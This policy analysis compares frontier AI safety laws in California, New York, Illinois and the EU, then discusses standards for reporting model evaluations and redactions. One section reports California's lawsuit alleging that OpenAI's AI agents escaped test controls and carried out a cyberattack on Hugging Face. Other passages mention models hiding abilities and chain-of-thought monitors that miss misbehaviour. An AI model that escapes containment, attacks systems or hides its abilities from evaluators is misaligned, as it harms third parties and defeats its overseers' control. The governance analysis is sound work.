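Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first law of its kind in the country and milder than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

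AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text of the law, which covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

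These companies have to deal with catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
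- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

This law would not require the company behind the medicine chatbot to test the doses it recommends, even if the company were large enough to be covered. If bad advice killed 60 customers over a year, the deaths would be separate incidents, and a mistaken dose is not on the law's list.

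A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, and its review of both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify any test, number of trials, amount of elicitation or tolerated failure rate. One of the ten subjects is the use of outside evaluators, but the text doesn't clearly require a developer to use any.

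When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can put all this in its model report. The law does not set a length or level of detail for the summaries, so readers may not learn how many trials a finding of no problems is based on.

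The developer also explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, so it has a good deal of control over when relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool requires one.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use only internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The public cannot obtain them through a records request.

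SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which can indirectly bring the quality of a developer's evidence under scrutiny. Suppose a developer announces that "extensive testing" shows its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, when it ran only 50 multiple-choice questions. The state could argue that the claim was misleading, even though the law required no particular test. But the bar does not apply to statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances, and developers can reduce their legal risk by claiming less. The law doesn't define "materially". A court might borrow the test from securities law, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

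Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish a required document, mislead the public, fail to report an incident or don't follow their own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but this penalty clause does not cover them.

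SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety risks when they report violations. It does not give the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services a specific power to test a model or inspect a laboratory, so these employees may be the state's best chance of learning that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the developer would have made that determination itself.

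The governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert from the firm Wiley. The amended text, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not contain the prohibition.

The amended Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and nearly the same rules on transparency reports, misleading statements and redactions. Unlike SB 53, it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A promise of "appropriate testing" would therefore be harder to defend in New York than in California. But a developer could still meet this requirement by describing a poor testing method in detail.

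New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the Act. The office can adopt regulations and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. For example, it might require developers to publish the number of trials behind each clean result. It is less clear whether the office could set a minimum number of trials, because the additional requirements the Act mentions concern reporting and publication.

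Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer can file one without showing that its model is safe.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### Illinois and the annual audit

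Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

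Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor must check whether the developer ran the tests it promised.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any "material deviations". The Act defines neither phrase. Suppose a framework calls for 50 prompts and the developer runs 45, with no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5.8% to 6.4%, and an auditor could reasonably call the deviation immaterial. If the missing five were the only prompts in Spanish, the auditor should probably report the omission. If the developer ran all 50 on the wrong version of the model, it would be hard to call that substantial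 compliance.

The Act does not require the auditor in any of these cases to decide whether 50 prompts were enough. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and may have to recommend improvements, but the recommendations concern compliance with the Act. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a company fully complies with a framework that most experts consider weak.

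The Act also does not specify whether audits must provide reasonable or limited assurance, which are different levels of confidence. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but Lam and colleagues found no consensus on how to audit an AI system. Auditors can adapt the accountants' methods to check specific promises, such as a commitment to run a particular test before every release. If the framework promises only "robust" testing, they have almost nothing to check the testing against.

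The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

The developer must give its auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it published. To protect secrets, it can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The Act does not mention access to the model, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a test would have to argue that the model is one of the necessary materials.

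Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may redact it then too. The officials best placed to notice a bad redaction may therefore see little more than the public does.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

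### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act covers many of the same companies. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

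Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that don't sign it must satisfy the European Commission another way. The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to assessing four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose.

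The code sets stricter requirements for tests than any of the state laws. Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous and at least state of the art. Elicitation must match what realistic attackers could do and reduce the chance that a model hides its abilities, but the code doesn't specify how many trials this takes. The "state of the art" standard also compares a developer with its peers, so it offers limited protection where the whole field is weak. For example, almost no AI laboratory reports how often its tests catch a model with a known fault.

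Before release, a signatory must decide whether each risk is acceptable, using criteria that it writes itself and must defend to a regulator. The criteria must include measurable tiers of risk and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must not go ahead until it has reduced them.

Signatories also need independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or unless they searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

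The results go into a model report for the Commission's AI Office, in which the signatory has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information or details that would weaken a safeguard, so a hospital choosing a model may never see the full reasons for its release.

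Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 100 times the highest penalty for a single violation in the three states.

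### The four regimes compared

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What developers must assess | Catastrophic risk, as set out in their own frameworks | Same | Same | Four named risks and any others they identify |
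| Wording on sufficiency | Describe how the developer "approaches" testing | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" testing | As in California; auditor reports on substantial compliance | State-of-the-art evaluations; risks acceptable under justified criteria |
| What the public sees | Framework and summaries of results | Same | Same, plus the redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, security, public safety, legal duties | Same | Same | Commercial secrets; details that would weaken safeguards |
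| Who checks | Attorney General | Attorney General and a state office | Attorney General, a state agency and a yearly auditor | The Commission; external evaluators test most new models |
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Attorney General can sue | Attorney General can sue | Auditor checks; Attorney General can sue | Commission can check |
| Was the framework good enough? | No direct check | No direct check | No direct check | Commission can judge |
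| Minimum number of trials | None | None | None | None |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. A developer may find it easier to write one framework that is detailed enough for New York and satisfies Illinois's auditors than to write three.

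### Bills about auditors, and a voluntary accord

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern the people and organisations that check AI systems. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved independent organisations certify AI models. An early version would also have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. These organisations could judge whether testing was good enough, but the protection would be hard to justify if their criteria were weak. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would make auditors easier to hold to account but would not specify how much testing they should expect.

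In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. But a company that falsely claimed to keep its commitments might break SB 53's rule against misleading statements if the claim concerned how it manages catastrophic risk.

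### California's suit against OpenAI

Older, more general laws can also apply to AI testing. On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents that included a July cyberattack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws.

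Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them with too little supervision, in an environment with flaws the models could exploit. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these sessions under strict control and constant oversight, but it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

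Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive and that its lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His office had served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September.

The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in a formal investigation. Bonta now claims that OpenAI answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. His office also claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues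 OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct. No court had tested his allegations when The Vanguard USA reported the filing. Bonta defended the new lawsuit in his weekly newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

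If the case goes to judgment, a court may have to decide whether OpenAI took adequate precautions during testing, regardless of what its framework promised. SB 53 has no such check on quality, though the court's review would come only after the harm. The court would also need to be careful in judging the removal of safeguards, because evaluators often have to switch them off to find out what a model can do. The stronger complaint is about doing this without secure containment and monitoring.

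### The case for flexible wording, and the case against

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends SB 53's approach. It argues that policymakers who write detailed rules too early may entrench ineffective ones, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets AI companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

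The history of testing supports part of this argument. The evaluators' first test of GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws badly understated the danger. If a legislature had written that test into law, developers would have been required to use it and might have treated passing it as proof that they had done enough.

Verification is the weaker part of California's law. SB 53 requires no audit, and much of what the state receives is the companies' own summaries. Singer and colleagues accept that the law should not be the final step and that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Since working on the report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives developers' reports, and one adviser to OpenAI. These organisations have a stake in how the law operates, though that doesn't make the report's argument wrong.

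The case against flexible wording is that it lets the regulated company decide what is sufficient. The company picks the thresholds, chooses the tests, interprets the results and writes the summary. None of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded specified a maximum acceptable probability of severe harm, and the state laws do not require companies to specify one.

The penalties may also discourage precise promises. A developer that promises to limit successful attacks to no more than 1% violates its framework if 2% succeed, but a violation is much harder to prove if it promised only "strong safeguards". The fines are too small to explain much of the vagueness on their own, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, but they still give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

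California's legislators recognised that publication would not be enough for safety. They wrote in SB 53's opening findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but none of the law's operative sections imposes a general duty of due care.

Publishing frameworks puts some pressure on developers because outsiders can compare them and see when they change. A large developer can still weaken a threshold, but the law requires it to publish any materially changed framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

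Lawmakers could also leave the choice of tests and thresholds to developers while requiring them to state those choices in numbers. A developer would have to publish the failure rate it tolerates for each harm, the number of trials it ran and the chance that its tests would miss a faulty model. If it could not give a number, it would have to explain why. New York's new office may be able to require much of this through its power over reporting and publication. Auditors in Illinois would have specific figures to check if developers published them.

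## What an evaluation report should contain

Suppose a developer tests whether its chatbot will help people make poisons, and its model report states that "no harmful outputs were observed". Readers cannot tell whether the testers sent ten requests or ten thousand, whether the filter was on, or who decided what counted as harmful. The developer could write this instead:

> We sent version 4.2 of the chatbot, the version now on sale, 520 English requests for help in making common poisons. The filter was on, and we took one reply to each request. Two toxicologists counted a reply as a failure if it would help someone with no training in chemistry to make the poison. They found no failures among the chatbot's replies, and they caught all 40 working recipes that we had hidden among them. We wrote the requests in 52 families of ten similar requests. Allowing for this similarity (ρ = 0.1), we are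 95% confident that the chatbot fails on at most 0.8% of requests like these. We did not test follow-up questions, other languages or disguised requests. Before testing, we decided to delay the release if we found even one failure.

The threat model here is a customer with no training, so the result is weak evidence about a chemist, who might use hints that the toxicologists judged harmless. The unit of evaluation is one reply to one request. If the testers had taken five replies to each, readers would also need the number of bad replies, which Anthropic left out of its model card for Claude 2.

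The hidden recipes check the toxicologists' accuracy. A toxicologist who catches all 40 could still be missing up to 7% of recipes, but that would raise the bound only to about 0.9%. The list of untested conditions is a short coverage statement.

Readers may find the longer version less reassuring because the bound allows for up to eight recipes in 1,000 requests, which they could not have learned from the original sentence.

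### The STREAM standard

When evaluators test what a model knows, they usually report a score instead of a count of failures, and readers need other details to interpret it. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. The criteria fall into six groups:

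| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the ability; what score would show that the model has or lacks it; a sample question |
| Test construction and marking | 9 | Number and type of questions; who wrote the answer key; how far the markers agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and computing limits |
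| Model performance | 3 | Average or highest score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Which people took the test, how they did and what help they had, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have overturned it; how long staff had to consider the results; serious disagreements |

The name of a test is not enough to identify it. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a laboratory benchmark, ProtocolQA, that the company had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the score with scores on the original.

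McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples show why readers need both a baseline and the test conditions. A model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, while 15 experts with doctorates average 62%. If both took the same test, the model appears to know less than the experts. But with better scaffolding, more computing time and the best of five attempts, the model averages 63.7%. The experts had eight hours and internet access, and were paid $200 an hour. If they had been rushed or unpaid, they would probably have scored lower, and the model would have looked more dangerous than it was.

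Evaluators must also explain what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For example, they might decide in advance that a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that a model lacks an expert's skill at fixing failed experiments. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has that skill, because choosing from a list of answers is easier than helping in a real laboratory.

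A grader gives each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing. For example, a developer earns half a point for giving a confidence interval and the other half for also stating how many times it ran the test. Only 20 of the 28 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, because six concern the marking of open-ended answers and two are for tests without a human baseline.

All the information must be in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks throughout.

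Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to grade a finished report. The grade applies only to the reporting, not to the testing or the model. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a very poor test, because outsiders could then see its flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

By October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) had used STREAM to compare companies' recent reports. The standard was still in its first version, which covers only benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as hacking. Experiments with human participants need additional rules, partly because researchers studying terrorism cannot recruit terrorists and have to explain whom they chose instead.

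### Kaur's template and Evaluation Cards

STREAM requires developers to explain how strongly a low score suggests that a model lacks an ability, but it doesn't require them to measure how often the test detects the ability in models that have it. Kaur's template for reporting clean results includes that detection rate. An evaluator completes the template's 22 fields once for each harm and model. The fields also include the exact numbers of trials and failures, the unit counted, the correlation between similar prompts and the strongest claim that the result supports.

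The last field is for harms that may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out. Kaur wants evaluators to admit this and name the other evidence they are relying on, instead of promising a larger benchmark.

Kaur argues that laboratories already have the data to complete the template. That is probably true of the counts but seems optimistic for the detection rates, which evaluators can measure only with control models.

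*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that developers have seldom adopted new reporting forms. The team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff to work out what a report should contain. Their software gathers published scores, benchmark descriptions and facts about models into one record. The software flags missing settings, thin documentation, scores that come only from the developer and scores that can't be fairly compared.

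The software also traces each score to the part of a benchmark that produced it. For example, it traces GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to the advanced section of a version called MATH-500.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, reviews 68 papers and presents a short summary format with a section for risk assessments by outsiders. It also calls for each developer to publish a procedure for challenging the developer's claims, with a named team and deadlines for replying, so that readers who find a mistake know where to send it.

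The first three proposals compare as follows:

| | STREAM | Kaur's template | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results covered | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Clean results for any harm | Published benchmark scores of all kinds |
| Who completes it | Developer or outside evaluator | Developer or outside evaluator | Mostly software, from public sources |
| Test conditions | Version, safeguards, prompts and tools | Procedure and unit of trial | Flags missing settings |
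| Uncertainty | Interval and number of runs | Bounds with and without correlation | Flags differences between reported scores |
| Plans made before testing | Developer states whether it registered its interpretation | Smallest detectable effect, set in advance | Left to linked registries |

STREAM, Kaur's template and Evaluation Cards would all give readers enough detail to see how a score came about, so they overlap most on test conditions and uncertainty. They differ more in the work they require. A developer whose biology evaluation found no problems could reasonably use STREAM to describe the evaluation and Kaur's template to report the statistics, while Evaluation Cards would help a buyer compare that developer with others.

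### Evaluations that nobody reports

A developer can fill in every field truthfully and still mislead readers by leaving out a test that went badly. Suppose a chatbot gives out a poison recipe once in 1,000 requests. It then has a 59.4% chance of passing a 520-prompt test, meaning that it gives out no recipe. If the developer runs three such tests and publishes only one that the chatbot passed, the chance of having a passing result to publish rises to 93%.

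Incomplete disclosure has been a problem in other industries too. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the drug company Merck deliberately obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

STREAM would not reveal the missing tests, because graders score only the evaluations that appear in the model report. Its criterion on advance registration doesn't solve this problem, because the wording lets a developer earn full credit by stating that it registered nothing and explaining what would have changed its conclusion.

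With Evaluation Cards, readers might notice a suspicious gap, such as a new model's missing score on a benchmark that the developer reported for its last model. They could not tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and hid the result. Similarly, Dhar and colleagues made a summary for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, in which every safety evaluation field contains "N.A." This means that they found no published result, but someone may still have run a test.

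Kaur's template would not expose a hidden test on its own either, but Kaur also proposes that developers publicly register the harms they will test, their sampling plans and their decision rules. Registration is the most likely of these ideas to reveal a missing evaluation. Its weakness is that developers need only register before they decide to deploy, when they may already have their results.

Developers should register each test before the first trial. They could give an outside body the model version, the number of trials and the rule for stopping. Later, they could use the model report to account for every registered test, including those they abandoned or kept secret. Evaluators need practice runs to find broken questions, so the rules should allow these and require developers to report how many they ran.

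A dishonest developer could still run a test informally first, then register it only if they expected the system to pass. An auditor could catch this by comparing the register with the company's computing logs.

### What developers report in practice

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about advanced models and found only one measured outcome for a yes-or-no harm that included exact counts of both failures and trials. No document contained the information about related prompts that readers need to interpret such counts. Kaur calls the review preliminary and is developing the full audit separately, so the review is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

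Reuel and colleagues used software to examine about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields they looked for.

In the study, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers could seldom check a developer's score against anyone else's. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. *All guides*, the EvalEval Coalition's guide to the cards, calls a category with only developers' own results a "visible blind spot".

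These figures cover all benchmarks, not just safety tests. The software may also miss details in developer documents it did not collect. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the collection of test results behind the cards holds about 230,000 results and is still growing.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for safety-related words in the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all the models had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But many of those fields held only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't describe any test or the failures that testers saw. More popular models were not better documented.

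A keyword search probably makes the cards look better than they are, because a developer can mention bias without having tested for it. So the 75.2% figure is a poor guide to how many developers reported a usable safety evaluation.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, looked more closely at three companies. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can catch misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman read the latest system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with research the companies had published in the previous year, and graded what they disclosed in five areas:

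| Information | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and details of the model's design | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Whether people can read the reasoning | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Whether the reasoning matches what the model actually computed | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Partial | Partial | Partial |
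| How much reading the reasoning helps, compared with watching actions alone | Full | Full | Full |

"Partial" typically means that a company covered only one subject or method, published the result only in a research paper, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Even where all three companies earned full marks, they used different tasks and measures, so readers cannot rank them. Most of the figures come from private tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

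Davies and Bearman chose the five areas from 21 candidates, partly because companies could realistically report on them. The audit therefore leaves out things that outsiders would like to know but developers are unlikely to reveal, which may make the companies look better than they are.

Disclosure can draw attention to a problem without solving it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The admission drew a lot of criticism, including from a US senator, but OpenAI still released the model.

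### Reasons to withhold details

Some details in an evaluation report would help attackers. A full transcript of a successful attack on a filter shows readers how to repeat it, and a biologist's test questions may reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Publishing questions can also spoil the test, because the next model may learn the answers in training. Kaur therefore wants independent bodies to keep some tests private.

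Developers also have commercial secrets to protect. Davies and Bearman accept that competitors could train their own models on a model's raw reasoning, which sometimes also contains dangerous information. Privacy matters when a test uses customers' conversations, and McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out details that would identify individual graders.

These reasons rarely justify withholding the basic numbers. An attacker learns little from the number of trials, the confidence interval or the qualifications of the markers. But an attacker would learn which attack to try from a high failure count for one narrow kind of attack. In that case the developer could combine that count with the counts for other attacks in the public figures and give the breakdown to a regulator.

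Developers can often black out part of an item instead of removing all of it. A sample question from McCaslin and colleagues omits the name of the pathogen and the steps for modifying it. Readers can still see what kind of task it is, what laboratory it assumes and how hard it is compared with the rest of the test.

### Different versions for different readers

Layered disclosure means giving each group of readers as much as it needs and can safely hold. For a test of biological abilities, the layers might look like this:

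| | Public summary | Regulator's version | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Type of attacker and harm | Specific pathogens and steps | Everything, including experts' notes |
| Questions | Number, type and a redacted example | A full sample | All questions and answers |
| Results | Trials, failures, scores and uncertainty | Results for each pathogen and attack | Every transcript, with permission to rerun tests |
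| Elicitation | Methods in general terms and hours spent | Prompts and successful attacks | The model, its tools and its raw reasoning |
| Omissions | What is missing and why | The missing information | Records that show whether anything else is missing |

Developers have already shared some of this with outsiders. Companies gave METR access to their internal models and the models' raw reasoning for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators raw reasoning where a particular check needs it. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share details of a model's design that are highly relevant to risk, though it worries about leaks.

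The arrangement works only if the inner layers contain more than the outer ones and someone competent reads them. A regulator needs a complete copy of the report, which Illinois law does not guarantee, and staff who can recognise a weak biology test.

Outsiders also need to know what readers with access to the withheld details concluded. Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for omitting sensitive details if it confirms in the model report that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them. This rule is sensible, but its value depends on what the statement covers, because an institute could truthfully confirm that it received the details without checking whether the developer's conclusion was right.

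### When a redaction misleads

Suppose a company runs four tests of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model scores below experts on three and above them on the fourth. The company leaves the fourth test out of its report for security reasons and writes that the model "scored below experts on every test described here". The sentence is true, but most readers would wrongly conclude that the model scored below experts on every test the company ran.

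Stating that the company "omitted some details for security" would not help much, because readers would probably assume that it had removed the names of pathogens, not an entire result that contradicts the other three. A vague description could leave the same false impression even under state laws that require developers to describe the kind of information they redact.

Removing a single number can also mislead readers. If the company reports no failures but blacks out the number of trials, readers may assume the test was large when it had only 12 trials. Twelve trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%.

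The company could prevent the first mistake with a note like this:

> We ran four tests and describe three. We have withheld the fourth, including its score, because the questions would reveal how to overcome a difficult step in making a weapon. That score indicates a higher risk than the other three, and we restricted access to the model because of it. A government institute has seen the full results, and its statement follows. We will reconsider publishing the fourth test in 12 months.

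Attackers would learn from the note that the model is good at something in biology, but not what. If even that is too dangerous to reveal, the company can leave out whether the score suggests high or low capability. The company then has to drop the public claim that the model is less capable than experts, because it knows of a result that contradicts that claim.

The institute itself should write a statement of whether a reader who saw everything would reach a different conclusion. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' model answers, the developer relies on unreported tests of 12 scenarios, calls them important evidence and reports that a panel of government experts agreed with its risk rating. Readers could trust that agreement more if the panel had signed it and listed any reservations.

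## Who sets the scope and controls publication

A government institute's statement about withheld results is worth little if the developer chose what the institute saw and could edit what it wrote. Outside evaluators usually work under an agreement with the developer that settles access and editing rights before testing starts.

Suppose the company behind the medicine chatbot hires an outside laboratory. At each stage of the arrangement, the company could make the result look better without publishing a single false sentence:

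| Stage | What the company could do | What it could truthfully publish |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Ask only about doses for adults | "Experts found no dangerous doses for adults" |
| Giving access | Offer the website's version but not the phone app | "Experts tested our chatbot" |
| Setting the time | Allow two days, enough for 300 questions | "They found no failures" |
| Arranging interviews | Offer only staff who never heard about an earlier, failed test | "Our staff answered every question the experts asked" |
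| Paying | Rehire only laboratories that report few problems | "Our payments never depend on the result" |
| Reviewing the draft | Remove the number of questions as confidential | "The experts wrote their own conclusions" |
| Publishing | Hold the report until the launch is over | "The experts' report is public" |

A test of 300 questions with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 1%, ten times the rate the pharmacy would accept. Readers could work this out from the number of questions, but the company removed that number from the draft.

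### The promises of September 2026

Independent evaluators have mostly tested models from outside the company, shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that many risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. It recommends embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would.

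That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step towards controlling the pace of AI development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says leading companies committed to giving such evaluators "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his pledge on September 12, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

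Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. It also gave up its right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can then describe what it removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

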